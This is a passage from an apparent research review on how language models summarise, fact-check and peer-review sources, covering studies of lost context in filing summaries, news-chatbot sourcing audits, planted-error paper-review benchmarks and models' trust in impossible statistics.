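To see what the summaries had lost, the researchers split the filings into single facts. Some were headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, and others were context, such as the comparison or warning a reader needs to interpret the rise. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the ordinary summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had flipped a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so extra length alone doesn't explain the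 recovery.

On one call, managers of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said they could not yet say how much business they might win from Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system. They also warned that older programmes might cause further losses. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed Golden Dome among the "main new upside" and left out the warning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kept both qualifications. Gemini made a neutral decision when given the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but when given GPT-5.4-mini's summary it predicted that the shares would rise.

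Lee and colleagues' prompt, which asked for context, improved summaries of the filings, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt made summaries worse. Perhaps naming what the model should keep helps more than only forbidding errors. But Lee and colleagues' prompt also said that another model would make an investment decision from the summary, and that the summary should preserve the direction of that decision. Some of the improvement may come from this description of the test.

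No people made these decisions, and a flipped decision is not necessarily a mistake. Managers write the filings and have reasons to sound confident. If a filing's tone was more optimistic than its numbers justified, a summary that corrected the tone could flip the decision and count as a failure. The prompt even included an instruction to preserve management's framing where it affected the interpretation.

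### Chatbots answering news questions

Many people ask a chatbot about the news and let it find the sources instead of giving it an article. The largest audit of this covered here is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and asked for answers that used their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

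The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, mainly because it often gave no usable link or credited a broadcaster with claims that the journalists could not trace. The rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

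Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC round in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 round. The two rounds used different questions and product versions, and fewer than 400 answers each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in its coverage of the EBU's call for enforceable rules on AI companies. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for readers, and their own staff did the rating.

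For sourcing, the journalists asked whether the cited source supported the claims in the answer. This check catches assistants that present a source's opinion as fact. Copilot, for example, told Czech users that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, which was a politician's opinion in an interview. But if a news story draws a conclusion that its own evidence does not support, an assistant can repeat the conclusion, link to the story and pass the check.

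The question about context could catch some of these cases, because raters had to judge whether a non-expert would get a complete answer that was not misleading. The raters sometimes objected to a slant that an assistant had taken from its source. When Copilot relied on FIFA's publicity and called the 2026 World Cup a "historic event for global football", Radio-Canada's journalists complained about the promotional tone. But FIFA is an obvious interested party, and a rater would be less likely to question a conclusion from their own newsroom. Checking that conclusion would have meant going back to the evidence behind the story.

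### A government report and the trial it cites

Mike Caulfield, who develops prompts for checking facts with chatbots, ran a small test that required models to notice when a source's evidence undercuts its own framing. For the test, described in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, he took a claim about stimulant drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the "MAHA Report" by the US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to the report, children's behaviour improved for 14 months in the one long-term trial of these drugs, but the benefit had gone by the third year.

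A reader would assume that a three-year trial had compared children on stimulants with children off them, and that the benefit had worn off. By Caulfield's account, no such trial exists. The study behind the claim, known as the MTA, was a 14-month randomised trial with four groups:

1. Closely supervised medication, at higher doses than usual.
2. Behavioural therapy.
3. Both together.
4. Ordinary care in the community, which usually included stimulants as well.

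Supervised medication worked better than ordinary care, so the trial mainly showed the advantage of a strict drug regime over a looser one. After 14 months the supervision ended and families chose their own treatment. The children from the supervised group were still doing better at 24 months. By 36 months the groups no longer differed in symptoms. But by then they also differed little in how regularly the children took their medication, and all four groups had improved since the start.

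Caulfield compares the stimulant follow-up to giving some people with hip pain a trainer who makes them stretch every day, while others stretch on their own. If the trainer leaves and both groups end up with the same habits and the same pain, this does not show that stretching stops working. Caulfield accepts that the long-term benefits of stimulants remain uncertain, but it is a mistake to present a follow-up that could not test for those benefits as evidence that there are none.

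Caulfield gave the models a screenshot of the paragraph and its footnotes, and asked whether the trial had found only a short-term benefit. The answers from three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT-4.5 agreed with the report. Only OpenAI's o3 answered that the loss of differences between the groups did not prove that the drugs stop working, because families had started, stopped and switched treatments. Its answer also included the false claim that the children who stayed on medication tended to have milder symptoms.

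This was a hidden mismatch because nothing in the screenshot revealed the problem. To notice it, a model had to look up the trial or remember it. Claude showed no sign of searching, and one of its answers began "Based on the text you've shared, yes", which is correct as a summary of the screenshot.

Caulfield then repeated the test with SIFT Toolbox (his 3,000-word fact-checking prompt) and a fixed series of further requests. An answer earned 50 points for each of three things: explaining that the study's follow-ups can't settle whether the drugs work, noting that children's treatment no longer matched their original group, and mentioning that critics of medication often misrepresent the study. It lost 20 points for each link that was invented or led to the wrong page.

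| Model | Points for the answer | Bad links | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 9 | −80 |
| ChatGPT-4.1 | 50 | 7 | −90 |

Claude's score comes from a shorter session because it reached a usage limit, but its verdict still changed markedly. Claude Sonnet 4 had endorsed the claim when asked the plain question. Given the fact-checking prompt, it rated the claim "Mostly False" in its first reply and explained that the later phases were observational.

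This one case shows that these models could pass on a serious misreading of a study and that at least one of them could catch it with a different prompt, but it doesn't show how often either happens. Caulfield wrote the prompt, ran each test once and scored the results himself. He also didn't test a claim that described its source correctly. A long prompt about fact-checking suggests that something may be wrong, so Claude might have called an accurate claim "Mostly False" too.

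### Three ways a summary can fail

These studies measure different failures, which the fulvestrant abstract can illustrate. A summary adds exaggeration if it says that fulvestrant is the better drug, which the authors never claimed. It drops qualifications if it reports the two-month gap in median time to progression but omits that the difference was not significant. It passes on the source's mismatch between framing and evidence if it repeats that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole.

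| Study | What the output is compared with | Adds exaggeration | Drops qualifications | Passes on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | The original abstract or article | Yes | Only if the claim becomes broader | No |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | The framing rate of human-written summaries | Yes, mixed with other slants | Not separately | No |
| Lee and colleagues | The decision after reading the full document | Not separately | Yes | No |
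| EBU | The cited source and the journalist's own knowledge | Yes | Yes, under context | Only if the journalist doubts the source |
| Caulfield | The trial that the report cites | No | No | Yes, in one case |

Yun and colleagues' study adds some evidence on the last column, since spin in the abstracts carried over almost undiminished into the plain-language summaries. The remedies that worked in the other studies, such as checking a summary against its source, can remove a model's exaggerations and restore missing caveats. But a perfectly faithful summary of the MAHA Report would still give parents the report's claim that stimulants stop working after 14 months.

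## Experiments that plant contradictions in research papers

Caulfield knew what the stimulant trial had found, so he could tell when a model's answer was wrong. Researchers can create many such cases by taking real, sound papers and changing one finding, result or conclusion in each so that it conflicts with the evidence left in the paper. They then ask a model to review each paper, and they check whether its review points out the conflict. *Beyond Imitation* mentions an early version of this experiment from 2023, in which researchers reversed a key claim in the abstracts of 20 machine-learning papers.

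Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gives these two examples of planted errors:

| Kind of error | Original wording | Planted wording | What the rest of the paper shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "a 2.25× speed-up" | "a 2.5× speed-up" | A speed-up of 2.25× |
| Inflated claim | "performs comparably to prior methods" | "consistently surpasses all prior methods" | Results no better than comparable |

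Both are visible mismatches, but they test different skills. A reader can catch the first by noticing that two numbers differ, whereas catching the second requires judging what the results justify.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. When also told to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures, they found 22.2%. Both models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

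The easiest errors to catch were invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". This example contradicts itself within one sentence, so a model can spot it without consulting the results. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen between 17% and 28%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising.

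The models also scored papers more generously than human reviewers, who had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group of undamaged papers between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi does not report whether scores fell when a paper was damaged, but a model that scores good and bad papers alike is unlikely to mark one down for a single planted error. The study also did not measure false alarms, so the instruction that nearly doubled the hit rate may have produced more unfounded complaints.

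### Whether a damaged paper gets a worse review

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did compare the scores. They used 133 accepted papers on artificial intelligence and had GPT-4o-mini damage each one in up to three ways:

- Change a finding so that its conclusions no longer support it. The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or removed a condition.
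- Add something to a conclusion that no experiment showed. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version added "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- Weaken or reverse a result but leave the conclusion as it was.

The researchers made 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones, with changes such as British spelling in place of American or a few typing mistakes. Slight changes to the text can alter a model's review for no good reason, so the harmless versions show how much change to expect without any damage.

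A dozen systems then reviewed everything. Some were general models with a simple prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and others were built for peer review. For each system, the researchers measured changes in the overall score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments about the paper's reasoning. No system reacted significantly more to the damage than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures.

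A nonsignificant difference does not prove that there was no difference, as the fulvestrant trial showed. But Dycke and Gurevych also report the size of the effect:

z = |average change after damage − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

Averaged over the three measures, z was 0.13 for the most responsive system and below 0.08 for all the others. To simulate a reviewer that always noticed the planted flaw, the researchers added a comment about it to an existing review and lowered the score, which gave a z of 1.70. The real systems' effects were tiny, although the comparison is a little unfair to them. The simulated reviews were paraphrases of one another and varied little, while the real systems wrote quite different reviews even after a spelling change.

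The measures are indirect because a review could mention the flaw in one sentence and otherwise stay much the same. *ProReviewer* (2026) later reused these papers and had a model judge whether each review named the planted error.

### Errors that a model had already missed

Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that models found them immediately, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as changing it.

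Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, filtered out planted errors that were too easy to find. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and plant an error that undermined each claim. Each model then discarded those of its own errors that it considered too easy. A fresh copy of that model searched the damaged paper, and the researchers threw out any error it found. Only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived the whole process. The final benchmark has 713 damaged papers with one planted error each.

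Five models searched these papers explicitly for errors, unlike the reviewers in the previous experiment. Each model could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance.

| Model | Error in the first passage | Error in the first ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

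These rates cover only errors that a capable model had already missed, so they understate how often models catch errors in general. At the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors remaining in its set (53%), even though it had been told that one of the paper's claims had been broken. Whether a model finds an error also depends partly on chance. In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had planted and then missed during filtering, though the scoring was more lenient in that test.

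The top two models also returned the most passages, typically nine per paper, compared with four or five for the others. Some of their lead may come from guessing more. Xi and colleagues did not check whether the passages that missed the planted error contained real mistakes, and they did not test the models on papers without planted errors. A person using GPT-5 this way would have to read about nine flagged passages per paper, and for most of these papers none would be the planted error.

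### An audit with undamaged copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both hits and false alarms. They used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. Each paper had one undamaged copy and three damaged copies with up to four errors each, 357 in total.

The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or "general issues", and ranged from subtle to blatant. Two resemble the mismatches discussed in this report. One paper originally concluded with a call for better simulations of black holes spiralling together inside gas disks. The altered version added that turbulence will dominate such orbits in "any astrophysical accretion disk", which goes far beyond what the paper studied. Another paper originally said that earlier searches had given competitive limits on dark matter "for several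 leptonic channels", meaning certain ways dark matter might produce particles. The altered version dropped those words, so the cited research seemed to cover every channel.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers, including Skepthical, which the same team built. Skepthical combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations, and it downloads cited papers to compare them with the text. The others included single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The team also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples.

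| Reviewer | Astrophysics: planted errors found | Astrophysics: flags judged false | Machine learning: planted errors found | Machine learning: flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 471 words | 53% | 19% | 66% | 11% |
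| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 471 words | 21% | 27% | 49% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

Telling a model which errors to look for helped it find more of them, but also increased the share of its flags that were false. In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised Claude's hit rate by 16 percentage points and its share of false flags from 1% to 19%. The long prompt achieved the same hit rate with far fewer false flags, so a model can catch more errors without just being more suspicious. Skepthical found about as many errors as GPT-5.5 did with the 471-word prompt, with a much smaller share of false flags.

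The percentages of false flags are shares of all the flags the system raised. The false-alarm rates used so far can't be calculated here because nobody counted the sound claims in these papers. A percentage of flags can rise while the number of mistakes falls. On the 15 undamaged machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 were false. With the long prompt it raised 69, of which 9 were false, so an author would have had fewer false flags to deal with even though the percentage rose from 9% to 13%.

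#### How the team judged the flags

For the damaged copies, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared each review with the list of planted errors and voted on which ones the review identified. Another model call, with the full paper attached, settled uncertain cases. One of the researchers also judged one paper independently, without first seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the models had counted an error as found and the researcher had not.

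The undamaged copies were harder to judge because there was no list of right answers. A real paper can contain real mistakes, so a flag on an undamaged copy is not automatically false. GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear complaints from each review. The next check depended on the kind of complaint:

- For numbers, a program redid the calculation.
- For mathematics, Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the statement with computer algebra and a program that compares units.
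- For citations, two models read the cited paper, and a third broke ties.
- For general issues, three models read the full paper and voted.

Each flag was then classed as a real issue, false or ambiguous, and only the clearly false ones count in the table.

Mathematical flags were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematical flags made up half of all false flags.

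The 3% figure is encouraging because general issues include sweeping conclusions and contradictions between abstract and body. But it is less certain than the other results. The judges agreed much less about general flags on undamaged papers than about planted errors, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 instead of at least 0.90, and no person checked their verdicts. GPT-4.1 had also set aside complaints that were open to interpretation. Complaints that a conclusion goes somewhat too far are often open to interpretation, so the judges may never have seen many of the unfair ones.

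Skepthical and the test used the same module to check mathematics, so an error in that module could make Skepthical's mathematical flags look better than they were.

#### Which errors the systems missed

General errors did not get steadily easier to find as they became more serious. In machine learning, the nine capable systems together found 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the middle ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors were mostly typos and inconsistent notation, which are easy to see. The middle group included methods that conflicted with the results and references to evidence that the paper did not contain, which are closer to a mismatch between evidence and framing.

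Misrepresented citations were the hardest to find in astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Many of these citations are hidden mismatches. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was allowed to download papers for this test but never did. In machine learning, several systems found almost 60% of the citation errors without looking anything up, probably because they knew that field's literature better.

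### Figures that disagree with the text

The evidence that contradicts a claim may be in a picture. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 papers in which human reviewers had already noticed a conflict, so the errors are real. In one, the third of three setups receives text according to the caption, but the diagram shows it receiving a photograph.

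Six models wrote 1,445 reviews without being told about the contradiction. Of these reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% were accepted as identifying the contradiction. In a comparison, reviews mentioned the flawed figure only slightly more often than the nearest sound figure of the same kind (57.9% against 53.6%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. A detailed discussion of a figure is therefore poor evidence that a model compared it with the text.

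The team then changed one thing at a time, in a separate run with 186 reviews per condition:

| What the model received | Reviews accepted as identifying the contradiction |
|---|---|
| The paper and a neutral request | 4.3% |
| An instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The name of the flawed figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| Three figures that the model itself had chosen as most central | 4.8% |

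Only naming the flawed figure made a clear difference. Models had trouble choosing what to check, and letting them choose did not help, because the three figures they picked as central included the flawed one in just 34% of runs.

Even with the figure named, about four in five reviews missed the conflict. Naming it raised the share of reviews that expressed some concern about the figure from 20% to 82%, a much larger increase than in correct diagnoses. The models may have found other real problems, or they may have taken the mention of a figure as a hint to criticise it. No condition named a sound figure, which would have helped separate these explanations.

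The true detection rates are probably lower than those in the table. Two of the researchers checked 19 of the accepted diagnoses from the first run, and both confirmed only ten.

### Errors that nobody planted

Real papers contain many mistakes even after peer review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of the model looked for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and discrepancies between claims and results, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

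The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). To estimate how many errors the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the average paper would have about 3.9 real errors among its flags and 6.5 in total. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers all had at least one flag that the checker rated serious, the people confirming the flags had built the checker, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

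In every experiment in this section, a "clean" paper is only one that nobody has damaged on purpose, so it may still contain errors. If a model misses the planted error and flags something else, it may have found an error that was already there.

The 83% also conflicts with the finding that 67% of mathematical flags on machine-learning papers were false. Mathematics made up 54% of what the GPT-5 checker flagged. If the share was similar among the 316 flags, only about 31% of the mathematical ones would be false even if every false flag were mathematical. The second model may have removed many bad flags, or Skepthical's module may have rejected complaints that a person would accept. Either way, the 67% should not be taken as a general false-flag rate for models that check mathematics.

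Most of these natural errors are not overstated conclusions. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out matters of judgement, and many of the mistakes were minor. One exception is a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training.

#### Contradictions in cancer research

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models with people on 24 papers about whether a virus related to a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans. A trainee clinician-scientist had found 13 contradictions in the papers and discussed them with the team. Four models then read each paper in full and answered a long questionnaire that included a question about contradictions.

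| Model | Found by the human reader and the model | Missed by the human reader but found by the model | Invented or misread by the model | Of the 13, found when given only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 1 | No result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

GPT-5 missed 12 of the 13 known contradictions, but six of the eight it reported were real. If the test had counted only agreement with the human reader, it would have scored five of those six as false alarms. People and models seem to miss different contradictions, so using both would catch more than using either alone.

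The researchers attribute the poor results on full papers to limits on how much text a model can handle at once. The figure experiment suggests another explanation, since giving a model the relevant passages also tells it where to look. The questionnaire may have mattered too, because looking for contradictions was only one of its 77 items. All the isolated passages contained a contradiction, so the last column doesn't measure how often a model would have objected to a consistent passage.

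Another result from the same comparison is closer to overclaiming. One paper correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. The team had ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this paper 8 out of 10, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. The models had understood the study, but they accepted a correlation as support for nearly every criterion. A reader can make this mistake even when a paper doesn't contradict itself.

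### How planted errors differ from real overclaiming

A planted error usually leaves the correct version somewhere else in the paper. To catch the 2.5× speed-up, a model only has to notice that the figure in the results is 2.25×. In the fulvestrant abstract, the numbers are all consistent with each other, but the results are too uncertain to support "at least as effective". A model could be excellent at finding inconsistent numbers and still accept that conclusion.

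Real overclaiming is also a matter of degree. James and colleagues, who scored claims from machine-learning papers, call a claim "partially overstated" when the evidence supports some of it but not all. Many ordinary claims are like this. An author who tests a method on five datasets and calls it "effective" has gone slightly beyond the evidence, but few reviewers would object. If a model flags this claim, people could reasonably disagree about whether the flag is correct or a false alarm.

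Experts disagree even about planted errors. Three researchers judged whether edits made for Dycke and Gurevych's study had damaged a paper's soundness. Although the edits were highlighted, the researchers' agreement was only 0.20, on a scale similar to kappa. One source of disagreement was the inserted word "significant", which could be a statistical claim or just mean "large".

Dycke and Gurevych accept that their planted errors probably differ from natural ones, but argue that a system that fails on planted errors will also fail on real papers. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a planted error may be one altered sentence in the middle of a long paper, while a real overclaim is often in the title, abstract and conclusion, where a model is more likely to examine it. But an author who overclaims usually does so consistently, so the paper lacks the inconsistency that reveals many planted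 errors. Dycke and Gurevych's other claim, that success on planted errors does not guarantee success on real ones, is safer.

Deleting text may produce more realistic errors than changing it. If researchers remove the sentence saying that a survey covered only university students, the conclusion about "people" becomes too broad, but nothing left in the paper contradicts it. A model that sees only the altered paper may therefore be unable to detect the mismatch.

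Researchers could also change the size of an overclaim while keeping the evidence the same. Zubeldia and colleagues used three levels of severity, but these contain different kinds of error, from typing mistakes to false generalisations. For the fulvestrant trial, one version could conclude that the study did not show a difference, another that fulvestrant was at least as effective, and a third that it was clearly better. A model that judges the evidence should accept the first, question the second and firmly reject the third.

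## Why models that can spot a flaw still repeat the claim

Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin in nearly every abstract Yun and colleagues showed it, yet it still rated treatments more highly when the abstract contained spin. Finding a flaw and acting on it seem to be separate steps. Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied this gap in *Trust, but Don't Verify* by giving models statistics that could not be right.

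### Four sources and an impossible interval

Each test was an invented workplace chat in which sources disagreed about a number. In one, investors want to know what share of a start-up's customers stay with it. A senior partner guesses 45%, a bank's report gives 48%, and one of the start-up's customers says 45%. An analyst at the firm says 75%. The partner then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate.

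Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the 75%. Sometimes the analyst simply stated it. In other versions the analyst described 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, either without statistics or with a 95% confidence interval that was plausible (72% to 78%) or impossible (74.97% to 75.03%). In the remaining two versions the analyst used technical jargon that didn't suit the task, with or without a statistic.

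A short calculation shows what is wrong with the narrow interval. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage varies from sample to sample, depends on the proportion p and the sample size n:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

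The other two scenarios have subtler flaws. In a marketing chat, the analyst reports a P value of 0.00003 from an advertising experiment in 14 regions. A permutation test compares the actual split with all the others, and there are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the P value cannot be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In a public health chat, an epidemiologist estimating how many people have a disease reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical data, which are too noisy to agree that closely.

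To measure how far a model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

In the example, the other sources average 46%. A model that answers 46% has ignored the analyst and scores 0, while one that answers 75% scores 1. An answer of 65% scores (65 − 46)/(75 − 46), or 0.66.

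### What the models found and what they used

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each first saw the analyst's message alone, with a request to review it for statistical problems. The table shows how often the models named the specific flaw in that test and how often they questioned the same figure while reasoning about the full chat. The last two columns leave out GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is hidden.

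| Scenario | Named the flaw when shown the claim alone | Questioned the figure in the chat | Still endorsed the source after questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 12–29% | 48–77% |
| Marketing | 0–23% | 1–5% | 84–96% |
| Public health | 20–97% | 1–6% | 32–96% |

In one chat about retention, the analyst claimed 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's figure. In a public health chat, Opus suggested that the 0.97 correlation might reflect overfitting (a model matching the quirks of its own data), then cited it as a reason to trust the source.

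When nobody else agreed with the analyst, the average index for each model ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 with valid statistics and from 0.24 to 0.67 with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that a source that gives impossible statistics deserves no more trust than one that gives none. But impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. The published averages imply an index of about 0.4 with the description of the data alone. Valid statistics raised that to about 0.56 and impossible ones to about 0.51.

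A reader's estimate can shift towards a precise number even if the reader distrusts it. To rule this out, the researchers ran a version in which the models only had to choose the source they would rely on most. The models chose the source with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of tests, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim.

Technical language alone had much less effect. Unsuitable jargon moved the estimates little more than a bare claim did, so the models could distinguish sensible methods from senseless ones. But hints at a conflict of interest, such as the analyst having brought the start-up to the firm, changed the index by only 0.02 on average.

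### How well the tables support the conclusion

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics in isolation but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their tables support this much better for some scenarios and models than for others.

The test in isolation has no useful measure of false alarms, because all six models also criticised every valid claim. Naming the specific flaw is harder than complaining in general, and in one review Opus worked out the correct interval, which is convincing. But a reviewer who lists every problem they can think of will sometimes include the right one. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) shows the same difficulty. Four models caught between 89% and 100% of one type of planted flaw but differed widely in how often they flagged clean texts.

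The marketing scenario provides almost no evidence that the models had an ability they didn't use, since they rarely found the flaw even in isolation. They may have had good reason, because the analyst's message doesn't name the statistical test, and the P value is impossible only if it came from a permutation test.

In the retention scenario, the strongest models made some use of what they had noticed. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over chats with different patterns of agreement. Equal weighting would give each source 25%.

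| Scenario and model | Methods only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Public health, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Public health, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Public health, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

On retention, these three models gave the impossible interval almost no weight, as Pradhan and Goley recommend. Opus went further when it only had to choose a source, picking the analyst as most credible in 98% of chats with valid statistics, 94% with no statistics and 52% with impossible ones. The 74% figure hides this drop because it averages over all six models and all three scenarios.

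The public health results are the best evidence for their conclusion. Opus and Sonnet named the problem with the 0.97 correlation in at least 96% of reviews, but questioned it in only about 2% of chats. In the chats, they also gave the source more weight than when the correlation was a believable 0.71. Even here, it is too strong to call the 0.97 correlation "impossible". Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such correlations at about 0.75, but they also cite published values of up to 0.87.

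### Did the prompts produce blanket scepticism?

The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. The first, a general instruction to think critically about the sources, had little effect. The second was an instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the relevant checks, including whether the precision fitted the sample size, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist unrealistic because the person writing it has to know what kind of flaw to expect.

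The paper concludes that prompting produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". To test this, the table shows the index after adding the published changes to the starting values. Each cell gives the index for impossible statistics first, then for valid ones.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to check the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
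| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Some of these results look like blanket scepticism. When told to check the statistics, Sonnet cut its trust in both impossible and valid ones by about a quarter. But the same prompt cut Opus's trust in impossible statistics by 36% and in valid ones by only 7%. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's trust fell by 46% for impossible statistics and 7% for valid ones. If the prompts had simply made Opus and GPT-5.4 more suspicious, their trust in both kinds would have fallen by similar proportions.

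The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. Qwen and OLMo trusted both kinds more, perhaps because the checklist drew attention to the only source that had any statistics. Pradhan and Goley set a strict standard: a model should trust impossible statistics less without trusting valid ones any less. GPT-5.4 came close to meeting it. Prompting made some models considerably more selective, but it usually also reduced their trust in sound evidence. With the checklist, Opus's index for valid statistics fell substantially, from 0.68 to 0.50.

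These averages combine the three scenarios. Most of the improvement may come from the retention interval, which is the easiest flaw to find.

### Looking inside two open models

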